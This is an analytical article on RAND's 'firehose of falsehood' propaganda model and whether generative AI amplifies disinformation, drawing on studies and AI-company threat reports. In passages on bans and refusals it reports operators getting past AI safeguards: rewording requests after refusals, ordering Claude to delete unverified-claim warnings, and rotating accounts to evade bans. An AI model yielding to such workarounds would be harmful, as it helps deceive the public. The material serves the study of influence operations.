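# The "firehose of falsehood" model of propaganda and disinformation made with AI

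## The RAND model of 2016 and the evidence behind it

The "firehose of falsehood" is a name for fast, repetitive propaganda that comes in high volume over many channels and does not stick to the truth or to one story. Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, coined the name in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016). They used it to describe Russian propaganda since the country's war with Georgia in 2008, most visibly during its annexation of Crimea in 2014. Other writers have since applied the name to Donald Trump's public statements, to anti-vaccine activism and to a Chinese campaign against the BBC.

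Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation is spread without that intent. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state and often under false identities, to change what a target audience thinks or does. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Because they make propaganda almost free to produce, many people now expect them to make firehose campaigns far stronger. That expectation depends on the idea that volume persuades, and therefore on the evidence Paul and Matthews had for that idea.

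Their short paper describes Russian practice and then reviews research on the psychology of persuasion for findings that could explain why it might succeed. They call this review concise and "not exhaustive", and their subtitle includes the word "might".

### Many messages over many channels

Russian propaganda in 2016 included text, video, audio and still images, and spread through social media, satellite television and ordinary broadcasting. RT, the state-controlled international broadcaster, had a budget of more than $300 million a year and claimed over a billion page views. Dozens of other news sites hid or played down their ties to Russia. Paid commenters, or "trolls", ran thousands of fake accounts. According to Paul and Matthews, each commenter worked a 12-hour shift with a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters, or roughly one every five minutes.

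The quota comes from one man, Marat Burkhard, a St Petersburg blogger who spent two months at the company and described it in *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*, an interview with the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Other insiders give different figures. DFRLab's *The Russians Who Exposed Russia's Trolls* quotes a woman who came across the operation in 2013 and put the quota at about 100 comments a day, while a former employee in Davies (2017), a *Moscow Times* article, remembered about 200. The order of magnitude is probably right, though the exact number may have varied by year and department.

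Burkhard said his department commented on the forums of Russian municipal websites in teams of three. One person played the villain and criticised the authorities, and the other two answered him, one with a picture and one with a link. The team then moved to the next forum, covering up to 35 for a single topic. Burkhard suspected that "real people don't bother reading any of it at all." The famous quota therefore measures the campaign's output but not how many real people saw it. The comments may still have affected search results. Commenters had to include fixed keywords for search engines, and RFE/RL reports that one theme rose to the top of Yandex, the Russian search engine, although hardly anyone else had commented on it.

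Paul and Matthews base their claim that volume persuades on experiments from the 1980s in which several sources persuaded people better than one, especially when the sources gave different arguments for the same conclusion. People seem to assume that separate sources reflect separate points of view. When readers care little about a subject, the number of arguments can also matter more than their quality. People also tend to trust sources who resemble them, which is why propagandists pose as ordinary citizens. There is some evidence of this outside experiments. Good Authority, a political science site, found that in the Twitter debate about one disputed event of 2014, citizens drew more retweets than large media companies, with the exception of RT.

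Paul and Matthews conclude that more messages from more sources persuade better, "all other things being equal". The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, because every participant in the experiments received the messages. If three employees argue with each other on a forum that nobody else reads, they do not add to anyone's impression that many people agree.

### Speed and repetition

Propagandists who do not check facts can publish before journalists who do, and can even break the "news" of things that never happened. For example, VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that on the day in February 2015 when the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov was shot near the Kremlin, managers in the St Petersburg office ran between rooms reassigning people. Lyudmila Savchuk, who had infiltrated the office, recalled thousands of comments blaming the opposition, the Americans and the Ukrainians.

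In January 2016 monitors also saw several debunked claims return, including one that Poland's president wanted Ukraine to hand back former Polish territory. Some items reached ordinary news outlets. A false report about European visas for young Ukrainian men spread so widely in Ukraine's own media that the general staff posted a rebuttal.

Paul and Matthews argue that speed makes propaganda more effective because people tend to accept the first account they hear and favour it when a conflicting one arrives. They attribute the value of repetition to the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before.

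This effect is the best-tested part of the model. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later rate the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small studies with inflated results, repeated statements still scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones, which is a small effect.

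The effect of repetition is smaller still for the kind of material that propagandists use. For news headlines the difference was 0.17 standard deviations, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, tested 296 American adults on conspiracy theories and on false trivia of equal plausibility. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), repetition moved the average rating of the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95, so people still leaned towards "false" on average. Experiments with one earlier exposure cannot show whether a claim repeated for months would gain more belief or tire its audience.

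### Little regard for truth

Much of the propaganda in the firehose contains a good deal of truth, according to Paul and Matthews, but some of it is pure invention. In 2014 a social media campaign reported an explosion and a chemical plume in St Mary's Parish, Louisiana, where nothing had happened. A Russian television network showed a woman who pretended that Syrian refugees had attacked her in Germany. Propagandists invented sources too. RT credited the British blogger Eliot Higgins with evidence that Syrian rebels had carried out a chemical attack, although his analysis had blamed the Syrian government. The journalist Edward Lucas found that someone had published a Russian book under his name, full of opinions he did not hold.

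Paul and Matthews offer several reasons why audiences might accept false claims. People overloaded with information judge by surface signs, so a programme with a studio, a presenter and people introduced as experts gains some of the credibility of real news. A false claim is also more persuasive when it comes with false evidence or fits what the audience already believes. Paul and Matthews also cite the "sleeper effect", in which people discount a claim from a source they distrust, but over time forget where they heard it and retain the claim.

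Later work gives the sleeper effect some indirect support. Ye and colleagues found that when experimenters told participants a source was unreliable, its repeated statements seemed *less* true to them than new ones. But they note that this protection may depend on people still remembering the source when they judge the claim, so those who have forgotten it may be more likely to believe the falsehood.

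### Little regard for consistency

Different Russian outlets told different stories about the same event, and a single outlet would drop a failed story and take up another. The standard example is Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17), which crashed in eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. A Dutch-led investigation concluded in 2016 that a Buk anti-aircraft missile fired from land controlled by pro-Russian separatists had hit the plane, and that the launcher had come from Russia and gone back there.

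Russian sources gave other explanations. Paul and William Courtney, a former American ambassador, list three in RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016): a Ukrainian fighter jet destroyed the airliner, Ukrainian ground forces hit it while aiming at Vladimir Putin's plane, or Ukrainian air traffic controllers forced it over a war zone. In *Why Did MH17 Crash?*, Toal and O'Loughlin (2018) reviewed a week of evening news on Perviy Kanal, Russia's most watched channel, and found that the first two explanations appeared on the first night. Four days later, at a defence ministry press conference, officers made circumstantial cases for both a Ukrainian missile and a Ukrainian jet. An expert then combined the two on television, saying that the missile had damaged the airliner and the jets had finished it off.

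Paul and Matthews acknowledge that this inconsistency goes against the conventional wisdom on persuasion, and the research they cite is mixed. Inconsistency can hurt a source, for example when people examine its messages closely. But in some experiments, a source became more persuasive after changing its position, because the audience assumed that it had learned something or reconsidered. They add that people can easily excuse contradictions between different speakers as differences of opinion. They are unsure how much contradictions hurt a single prominent figure. Putin first denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were Russian and later admitted it, which, they write, "cannot be good for his personal credibility", unless people expect politicians to lie anyway.

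The experiments on changed minds seem a poor match for a ministry that offers two incompatible theories in one afternoon. The model also has an internal tension. Repetition helps a claim by making it familiar, but Ye and colleagues describe research suggesting that this works only if the meaning stays the same. Rewording does no harm, but a statement that links the same people and events in a contradictory way gets no benefit. A campaign that keeps changing its story should therefore lose some of the benefit of repetition, except for whatever the stories have in common. In the MH17 case, Ukraine was responsible in all of them.

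### Belief and doubt

Inconsistency makes more sense if belief is not the aim. Paul and Matthews write that Russia may succeed by persuading people directly or by confusing them and drowning out truthful reporting, and they mostly treat the two together. Paul separated them in a talk later that year, reported in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016). "A falling tide sinks all boats," he said, meaning that if most sources deserve distrust, people will also discount the few good ones. He and Courtney suggested another purpose, to put out many claims and see which catch on.

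Propaganda about MH17 may be meant to convince people that Ukraine shot the plane down, or to make them give up on the question. Success at the first would mean that more people say afterwards that Ukraine did it, while success at the second would mean that more answer "don't know" or trust accurate reporting less. Almost all the laboratory findings in the paper concern belief in particular claims. The closest evidence on doubt is a finding that hostile comments about a writer's expertise lower the writer's credibility with readers. The paper does not show that exposure to many conflicting stories makes people distrust true ones.

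The emphasis on contradiction also sets the model apart from the "big lie", a single enormous falsehood that propagandists repeat without variation. Cold War Daily's *Russia's "Firehose of Falsehood" propaganda model* (2016), a blog post on the RAND paper, draws a similar contrast with Soviet practice, which repeated one lie constantly. "Flooding the zone" is a phrase from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who saw the press as the main opponent and proposed to overwhelm it. It differs from the firehose model because the material can be genuine, such as a rush of executive orders that leaves reporters no time to examine any one of them. A politician can use both methods at once.

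### What happened with real audiences

Paul and Matthews did not measure the effect of any campaign. They say that Russia "seems to have enjoyed some success", but their examples are stories that other media picked up, which shows that the stories spread. They reason that Russian propaganda has certain features, that similar features persuade people in laboratories, and that the propaganda therefore has the potential to be highly effective. This is a sensible hypothesis, but the laboratory results may not apply to real propaganda, because a student who reads statements for an experimenter is paying attention, has no competing sources at hand and usually has no stake in the answer.

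Few studies seem to have tested contradictory propaganda on the people it was meant for. Toal and O'Loughlin come closest. They report a poll from late July 2014 in which the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, asked residents of Russia's largest cities why MH17 had crashed. About 46% named a Ukrainian missile and 36% a Ukrainian warplane. Only 3% named the separatists and 1% the Russian military, and 16% could not give a reason.

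These figures look much more like belief than doubt. The public was divided between two stories that cannot both be true, yet more than four in five people blamed the same culprit. We would expect this from the old experiments on multiple sources, in which different arguments also supported the same conclusion. *What Drives Perceptions of Foreign News Coverage Credibility?*, an experiment with 8,559 social media users in Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, similarly found that participants considered foreign news more credible when it fitted the dominant narrative in their country. Stories may be able to contradict each other without losing much credibility as long as each fits that narrative.

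It is harder to tell whether television *caused* the belief. In December 2014 Toal and O'Loughlin put the same question to 4,833 people in south-eastern Ukraine, Crimea and three breakaway regions that depend on Russia. They conclude that television habits influenced the answers more than anything else, but their estimates allow a different interpretation. People who trusted Putin were about 20 percentage points more likely to blame Ukrainian forces than people who did not, and residents of south-eastern Ukraine were 23 points less likely to do so than people elsewhere. Trust in television news added only 5 points. The conclusion holds if the regional difference reflects exposure to Ukrainian media, but it could reflect many other things, including how close people lived to the war. People also choose their channels, so loyalty to Moscow may explain both what they watched and what they believed.

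One result does fit the idea of doubt. Viewers of Russian channels were 6 percentage points more likely than others to answer "don't know". Toal and O'Loughlin suspect that some of them had noticed the evidence against Russia and preferred not to say so, but accept that others may really have been confused.

### The five suggestions

The paper's first suggestion, which is also its best-known line, is not to expect to counter the firehose with "the squirt gun of truth". Paul and Matthews thought that refutations were "seldom effective", since people forget which version was false. But they named three things that help: warning people when they are first exposed to the falsehood, repeating the correction, and offering an alternative account to fill the gap the falsehood leaves.

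Research since then has been more favourable to corrections. A correction has to repeat the false claim, which might make the claim more familiar and so more believable. Psychologists call this a familiarity backfire effect. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, looked for it where it seemed most likely, in corrections of claims that people had never heard. In the first of three experiments, some participants saw only an obscure claim marked with the word "FALSE" and a red cross. A week later the researchers compared them with people who had seen nothing. Across the three experiments, with 1,718 participants, the corrections did not leave people more misinformed than those who had never seen the claim. The results varied somewhat, but overall they were substantial evidence against backfire. An earlier study that they review found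 that belief in a false claim stayed below its starting level for up to three weeks after a correction, even among older people.

Ecker and Lewandowsky wrote some of the earlier research on which the RAND paper bases its pessimism, and they have given up only part of that pessimism. People often keep reasoning from a claim after they have accepted that it is false, so a correction reduces the damage without undoing it. The practical part of the argument also still holds, because inventing a story takes less time than checking one. Everyone assigned to a correction in these experiments saw it, but outside the laboratory many people who see a falsehood never see the correction.

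The second suggestion is to "put raincoats" on the audience by getting accurate information out early and showing people how propagandists try to manipulate them. The evidence for this is more mixed than Paul and Matthews hoped. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, a general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference to the illusory truth effect, whether it came before people first read the statements or before they rated them. But when participants learned that a particular statement was false or came from an unreliable source, the effect reversed on average, although simple "false" labels showed no clear benefit and few studies tested each type of signal. Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first read it cut the effect to about 0.10 standard deviations, but that protection seems to wear off after about two days.

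Paul and Matthews had in mind stronger protection against propaganda than a one-line warning. RAND and the education organisation IREX later tested two forms of protection in a randomised trial that used real Russian posts from the 2016 American election. Some participants saw short media literacy messages, and some learned where the posts came from. According to RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits Its Mark* (2020), the posts provoked strong partisan reactions, but Facebook users were less inclined to "like" a post once they knew that it belonged to a foreign campaign. Likes are a weak measure of whether anyone's beliefs changed.

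The other three suggestions put less weight on argument. The first is to counter the effects of propaganda rather than the propaganda itself. If Russia wants to weaken NATO citizens' willingness to resist aggression, for example, governments can build solidarity with the threatened countries without mentioning any Russian story. The second is to compete by putting out more persuasive information. The third is to reduce the flow of propaganda, with measures ranging from strict enforcement of platforms' terms of service to jamming and cyber operations in wartime. RAND (2018) returned to these ideas in its advice on Eastern Europe, urging governments to track, block and tag Russian propaganda faster and to offer Russian speakers other things to watch. Paul and Matthews cite no trial of any of the three, and they expected little from closing outlets one at a time, because losing one has little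 effect on a campaign with so many channels.

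## Whether AI lets propagandists produce more

The argument that AI will make the firehose much stronger has four premises:

1. Human labour limited how much a campaign could produce.
2. AI removes that limit without any loss of quality.
3. The extra material reaches people.
4. It changes what they believe or whom they trust.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew on the RAND paper in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. He predicted that states would use language models to attack social media and build fake websites "at a volume we have never seen before". Language models sometimes invent facts, which most users consider a fault, but Marcus thought this would suit propagandists who want to create uncertainty. He also contributed to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), which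 argues that AI can help propagandists overcome the cost and speed limits of human staff.

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) make the stronger claim that slopaganda, their word for unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends, differs from older propaganda by "orders of magnitude" in scale, scope and speed. They say the added repetition may strengthen the illusory truth effect. To illustrate the scale, they cite News Corp Australia, which was producing 3,000 local stories a week with AI, but that is a commercial publisher and not a propaganda campaign.

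The four premises amount to a multiplication:

effect = output × reach per item × change per person reached

A campaign that uses AI to publish ten times as many items could change no more minds than before if each item reaches a tenth as many people. Suppose a campaign publishes 100 items, each item reaches 1,000 people, and one reader in 1,000 changes their mind. The campaign changes 100 minds. If AI raises output to 1,000 items but each reaches only 100 people, the campaign still changes 100 minds. This calculation is crude because it ignores people who see several items and campaigns that work by crowding out other sources.

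### What the writing costs

Human-run campaigns were "expensive, slow, and difficult to scale", according to *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulating influence campaigns. At its height, the Russian campaign around the 2016 American election employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week, according to Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per employee per week, far below the quota of 135 comments per shift that Burkhard described, though the two figures presumably count different things.

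A language model can write the same amount of text for almost nothing. Burkhard's quota comes to at least 27,000 characters per shift. Companies charge for models by the token, a piece of a word that averages about four characters in English, so the quota is about 6,750 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the day's comments cost about 7 cents, less than a four-hundredth of an assumed wage of $30 a day. Russian text may need twice as many tokens, and the operator may throw away nine drafts out of ten, but even then the total is only $1.35. Other plausible prices and wages would not close the gap.

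*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) modelled the costs of producing propaganda at scale and found that language models need only "relatively low reliability" in producing usable text to save propagandists money. This makes sense if rejecting a bad draft takes much less time than writing a good one.

However, writing is only one of the costs of a social media campaign, which also needs accounts that look real, an audience for them, and ways to stop platforms from removing them. If writing makes up half the cost of each post, free writing lets the same budget pay for at most twice as many posts. Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown of these costs for a real campaign, so the saving is hard to estimate.

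### DCWeekly before and after AI

The best evidence from a real campaign concerns DCWeekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected a nearly complete record of its posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year, or about 94 a day.

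Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its stories word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After that date, the operators used AI to rewrite the stories, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched those that other outlets had published the same day. Some articles still contained text left over from this process. One from the first day of rewriting carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others ended with notes about their slant, such as a cynical tone towards NATO or a preference for Trump. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, presumably to help them choose which to use.

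Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published less in the two months before it switched to AI, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that, which avoids exaggerating the increase.

They also found a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that mix, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly over several topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though Wack and colleagues call it "almost twice". This entropy measures variety within individual articles, which is not quite the same as variety across the site.

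The change in sources is more persuasive evidence that the site's output became broader. With AI the site could take stories from Fox News and add the slant it wanted, or translate Russian state media into English. Its coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers adjusted for articles about Ukraine and Israel.

To test quality, Wack and colleagues showed American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analyzed responses from 880 of them. For articles from both periods, people who had read an article agreed with its main claim more than people who had not. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the website's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a respectable result for a model that is now very old, because partisan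 outlets had written the copied articles for their own readers.

Williams and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about quality by asking people to distinguish human writing from election disinformation written by 13 language models released between 2019 and 2024. For most models released since 2022, people failed to identify the AI text more than half the time.

The evidence on quantity is weaker because it comes from a before-and-after comparison of one site with no control group. Wack and colleagues accept that other things may have changed inside the operation when it adopted AI. Hamas also attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave every news site more to publish. Wack and colleagues had no information about the operation's costs.

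Copying a story takes less work than rewriting it with AI, so a shortage of writers cannot have limited DCWeekly's output before September. AI may have raised output by giving the site more sources and making it easier to choose among them. But publishing 2.4 times as many articles does not mean publishing 2.4 times as much disinformation, because most of the articles were probably filler. They made the site look like a real newspaper so that readers would believe the dozen or more invented stories the operation planted there, largely about Ukrainian corruption. The best known claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

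Some propagandists still fill their websites with copied articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes credited to the wrong author. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that promoted the site.

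### Translation and variety

Propagandists in Taiwan and India seem to have valued AI more for help with languages and for making a message look widespread than for deception. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who work against propaganda, and in India also to influencers and political consultants who make political content. Many interviewees had expected a wave of deepfakes, meaning realistic fake recordings that damage a candidate, but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, for example with cartoonish pictures of politicians, partly because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

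AI was more useful for producing many versions of one message. Campaigns used to have many accounts paste the same text, which fact-checkers and platforms could easily spot. An Indian influencer said ChatGPT writes more varied captions than a hired writer, so a paid campaign looks less like spam. In this case AI replaced the writers, but the operators still paid people to post the captions because labour in India was cheap.

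AI also makes it easier for propagandists to avoid the language mistakes that give them away. People in Taiwan had long recognised Chinese operations by errors in converting the mainland's simplified characters into the traditional ones that Taiwan uses. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, had noticed accounts that argued in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum and in fluent English about the United States at the same time, which he thought real Taiwanese users could not do. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the result to an attack that floods a website with requests until nobody else can use it.

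Some operators also tailored messages to narrow groups, such as a particular caste or occupation in India. Daepp and colleagues note that the most extreme version of this tailoring uses a model of each individual's opinions. They cite Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson's 2025 work on documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy.

These interviews are good evidence of what people found useful, but they cannot show how much total output rose. The Taiwanese interviewees were also outside observers who had to infer that AI was involved.

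### What AI companies see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran the one with the most articles. It published at least 8,913 in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Anthropic believes the agency worked for paying clients, because the sites took different political sides. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

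DCWeekly alone had published more than twice as many articles in eight months of 2023. LKM's advantage was that one operator could run what looked like 70 separate newsrooms on several continents.

A smaller case shows more clearly what AI can do for one person. A man in rural Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that had Claude write fake Bengali news. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts for another AI system. He produced at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube.

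Other operators used AI to manage staff and accounts. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic ran propaganda through a local radio station and used Claude to draft employment contracts, score the staff's articles for loyalty and recommend whom to dismiss. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a system for managing about 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia. The system made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before the operators used it, and regularly changed the account's internet address to avoid detection. AI can therefore reduce some of the work other than writing, though the need to prepare accounts in this way suggests that usable ones were still scarce.

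Anthropic chose these nine cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample of propagandists. It also cannot compare what most of the operations produced with what the same people would have produced without AI. Its claims that operators worked at a scale that normally needs a team are plausible, but they are estimates.

### Swarms

Most of these operations still depended on people to choose the message. The more worrying forecasts concern "AI swarms", which would need much less direction. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep partly stable identities or roles, share information, adapt to the reactions they get and pursue a common aim with some independence. A large volume of AI-written posts does not meet this definition, and neither do 1,000 accounts that repost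 messages from a central source on a schedule.

Their paper, published in October, ranks operations by how much AI does:

- People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
- People direct a set of fake personas, each with its own identity.
- Agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
- Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves.

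DCWeekly is at the bottom of this ladder, and the Malaysian platform is probably one step up. One operation in Anthropic's report came closer to the third step. People working for an Iranian opposition group used a shared agent that could keep producing content from stored instructions without a person directing each session, though a committee still approved material.

Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with AI supplying volume and translation while people supply local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts. One reason is that models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes automated propaganda in those languages less convincing. It also makes automated moderation less reliable.

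### Which features of the firehose AI strengthens

AI helps propagandists most with volume and the number of channels. A small group can use it to write in many languages, turn text into video and invent staff for dozens of outlets. AI can also vary the wording so that fake sources look independent of each other. The RAND model treats this apparent independence as part of what makes the sources persuasive, so varied wording may matter more to a propagandist than the extra volume.

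The gain in speed is probably smaller, since propagandists who skip fact-checking were already fast and copying a story word for word takes hardly any time. AI does let propagandists publish many versions of a story at once, as when LKM's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. It also helps them repeat a claim in different words, which makes the campaign harder to detect without weakening the illusory truth effect.

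Disregarding the truth never took much work, since anyone can make up a story. AI makes it easier to support the story with fake documents, photographs and experts. Marcus's point about invented facts seems less important in practice, because propagandists usually know which falsehood they want to spread. In one Russian state media case, Claude marked claims as unverified and the operator told it to remove the warnings.

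AI could make propaganda more or less consistent. It makes it very easy to rewrite the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, as LKM did. But several operators gave their models permanent files of doctrine, approved sources and banned words, and reused those files across hundreds of sessions. A human troll farm with many departments would struggle to be as consistent. AI campaigns may therefore contradict themselves less than the ones Paul and Matthews described, unless the operator wants contradictions.

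### Bans by AI companies

Paul and Matthews's last suggestion was to reduce the flow of propaganda. In 2016 that meant acting against channels and accounts. AI companies can now also act against its production by training models to refuse requests for it and banning the people who ask. They sometimes see a campaign while its operators are still planning it, which social media platforms rarely do.

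Refusals have a limited effect. Williams and colleagues found that most of the 13 models they tested complied with requests for election disinformation without any trickery, and the few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections. Anthropic reports several refusals by its newer models. One refused when the operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and he used anonymous sources instead. The Malaysian platform's operators reworded their requests until they could continue.

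Bans hinder operators more, but many find ways around them. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Iranian users hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers. After OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, Anthropic found a campaign in Kenya that produced fake grassroots tweets in batches of 50. Such cooperation makes it harder for operators to move from one company to the next. An investigation can also expose much more than the AI text, as when a few ChatGPT posts led OpenAI to the whole Burke Institute.

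Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken bans much more, because no company can see what users write or close their accounts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small models on ordinary computers and found that they could consistently maintain a political persona, which means individuals could produce propaganda with them. The paper adds that consistent personas may be easier to detect. Nine of the 13 models that Williams and colleagues tested were free to download, and GPT-3 was good enough for DCWeekly. For short political posts, a ban is now mostly an inconvenience to a technically capable propagandist.

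Even so, Russian and Iranian operators continued to use American commercial models in 2026, despite the risk of exposure. They may want better translation, or help with software and planning that small models cannot give. Many others may have already switched to open models without appearing in AI companies' reports, which can only include people who use those companies' products. Schroeder and colleagues say that the use of small open models in real coordinated campaigns "remains untested". If propagandists do switch, social media platforms could still remove their accounts, but investigators would no longer see how the campaigns work.

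## Whether the extra material reaches people, directly or through chatbots

A well-known objection to the third premise is that propagandists are short of readers, not material. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the internet already holds far more false material than anyone could read, yet most people see little of it because they mainly follow mainstream news. The minority who like false stories already have plenty to choose from. If demand limits how much false material people read, a campaign's extra items mostly compete with each other and with everyone else's falsehoods. Simon and Altay returned to the question after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and still considered the fears exaggerated.

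Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, came to a similar view from the campaigns he had seen. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said that AI helps propagandists produce more content and translate it better, but does not solve their main problem, distribution.

Human-written propaganda had the same problem. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined the reach of the St Petersburg company where Burkhard had worked. The researchers surveyed almost 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and collected posts from the accounts these people followed to estimate how many Russian posts each person could have seen. About 15 people, or 1% of the users, accounted for 70% of the exposures. The most exposed users were mainly strong Republicans.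 Posts from news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The study covers one platform and cannot rule out small effects. But most of the sample saw few or none of the posts that made the agency famous, which shows that the number of posts can be a very misleading measure of their reach.

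### Campaigns with and without an audience

Some AI campaigns have failed to reach many people. In August 2024 OpenAI banned the accounts of an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write about the American presidential race and other subjects. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reported no sign that the material had reached "a meaningful audience". Most of the social media accounts that shared it got little engagement, according to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024).

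Another Iranian operation did better with very few articles. OpenAI exposed it as "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). The operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and used ChatGPT to revise their articles and write cover letters to editors. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), a German summary of the findings, reports that about a dozen outlets published almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, which is as many as DCWeekly used to publish in a day.

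The same operators also posted comments in bulk, often within minutes of each other. They sent more than two dozen bursts of hostile replies to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain. Most of the comments drew only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rates the spread of such campaigns on a six-step scale, and it rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. The comparison is unusually good because the same people used the same tools for both. However, the scale ranks how far material travels and does not count readers. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but nobody has published how many of them read an article by an invented journalist.

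The placements also varied in quality. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) mentions an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles under four of the names. But the articles on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, appeared in a community section where anyone can post without an editor's review.

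Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago. If he is right, AI increased the reach of each item rather than the number of items. The method is older than generative AI. Jessica Brandt, a former American intelligence official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that Russia placed articles under a false name in 2016 and hired unwitting freelance journalists in 2020.

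The operation that OpenAI thought had spread furthest of any it had seen hardly depended on AI content. The Russian operatives behind it used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

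Those reports are poor evidence of reach, because people who sell or run propaganda have a reason to inflate their results. The Russians took credit for events they had not caused, and the Iranians counted views of the posts they had commented under as views of their own comments.

A campaign can also get attention by contacting people whose job is to check claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) describes how Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, flooded analysts with requests to debunk its material. A fact-check can then bring the claim to readers who would never have seen it. Ecker and colleagues' experiments suggest that this does those readers little harm, but the requests still use up fact-checkers' time.

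Influential people can bring a story to many more readers. Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos, spread claims that Ukrainian officials had bought yachts and villas with Western aid. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that these claims reached JD Vance, then a senator, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene.

### How chatbots pick up planted claims

The argument about scarce attention assumes that people who do not want propaganda will rarely come across it. Chatbots weaken that assumption, because someone who asks an ordinary question may get a propagandist's answer without visiting the propagandist's website.

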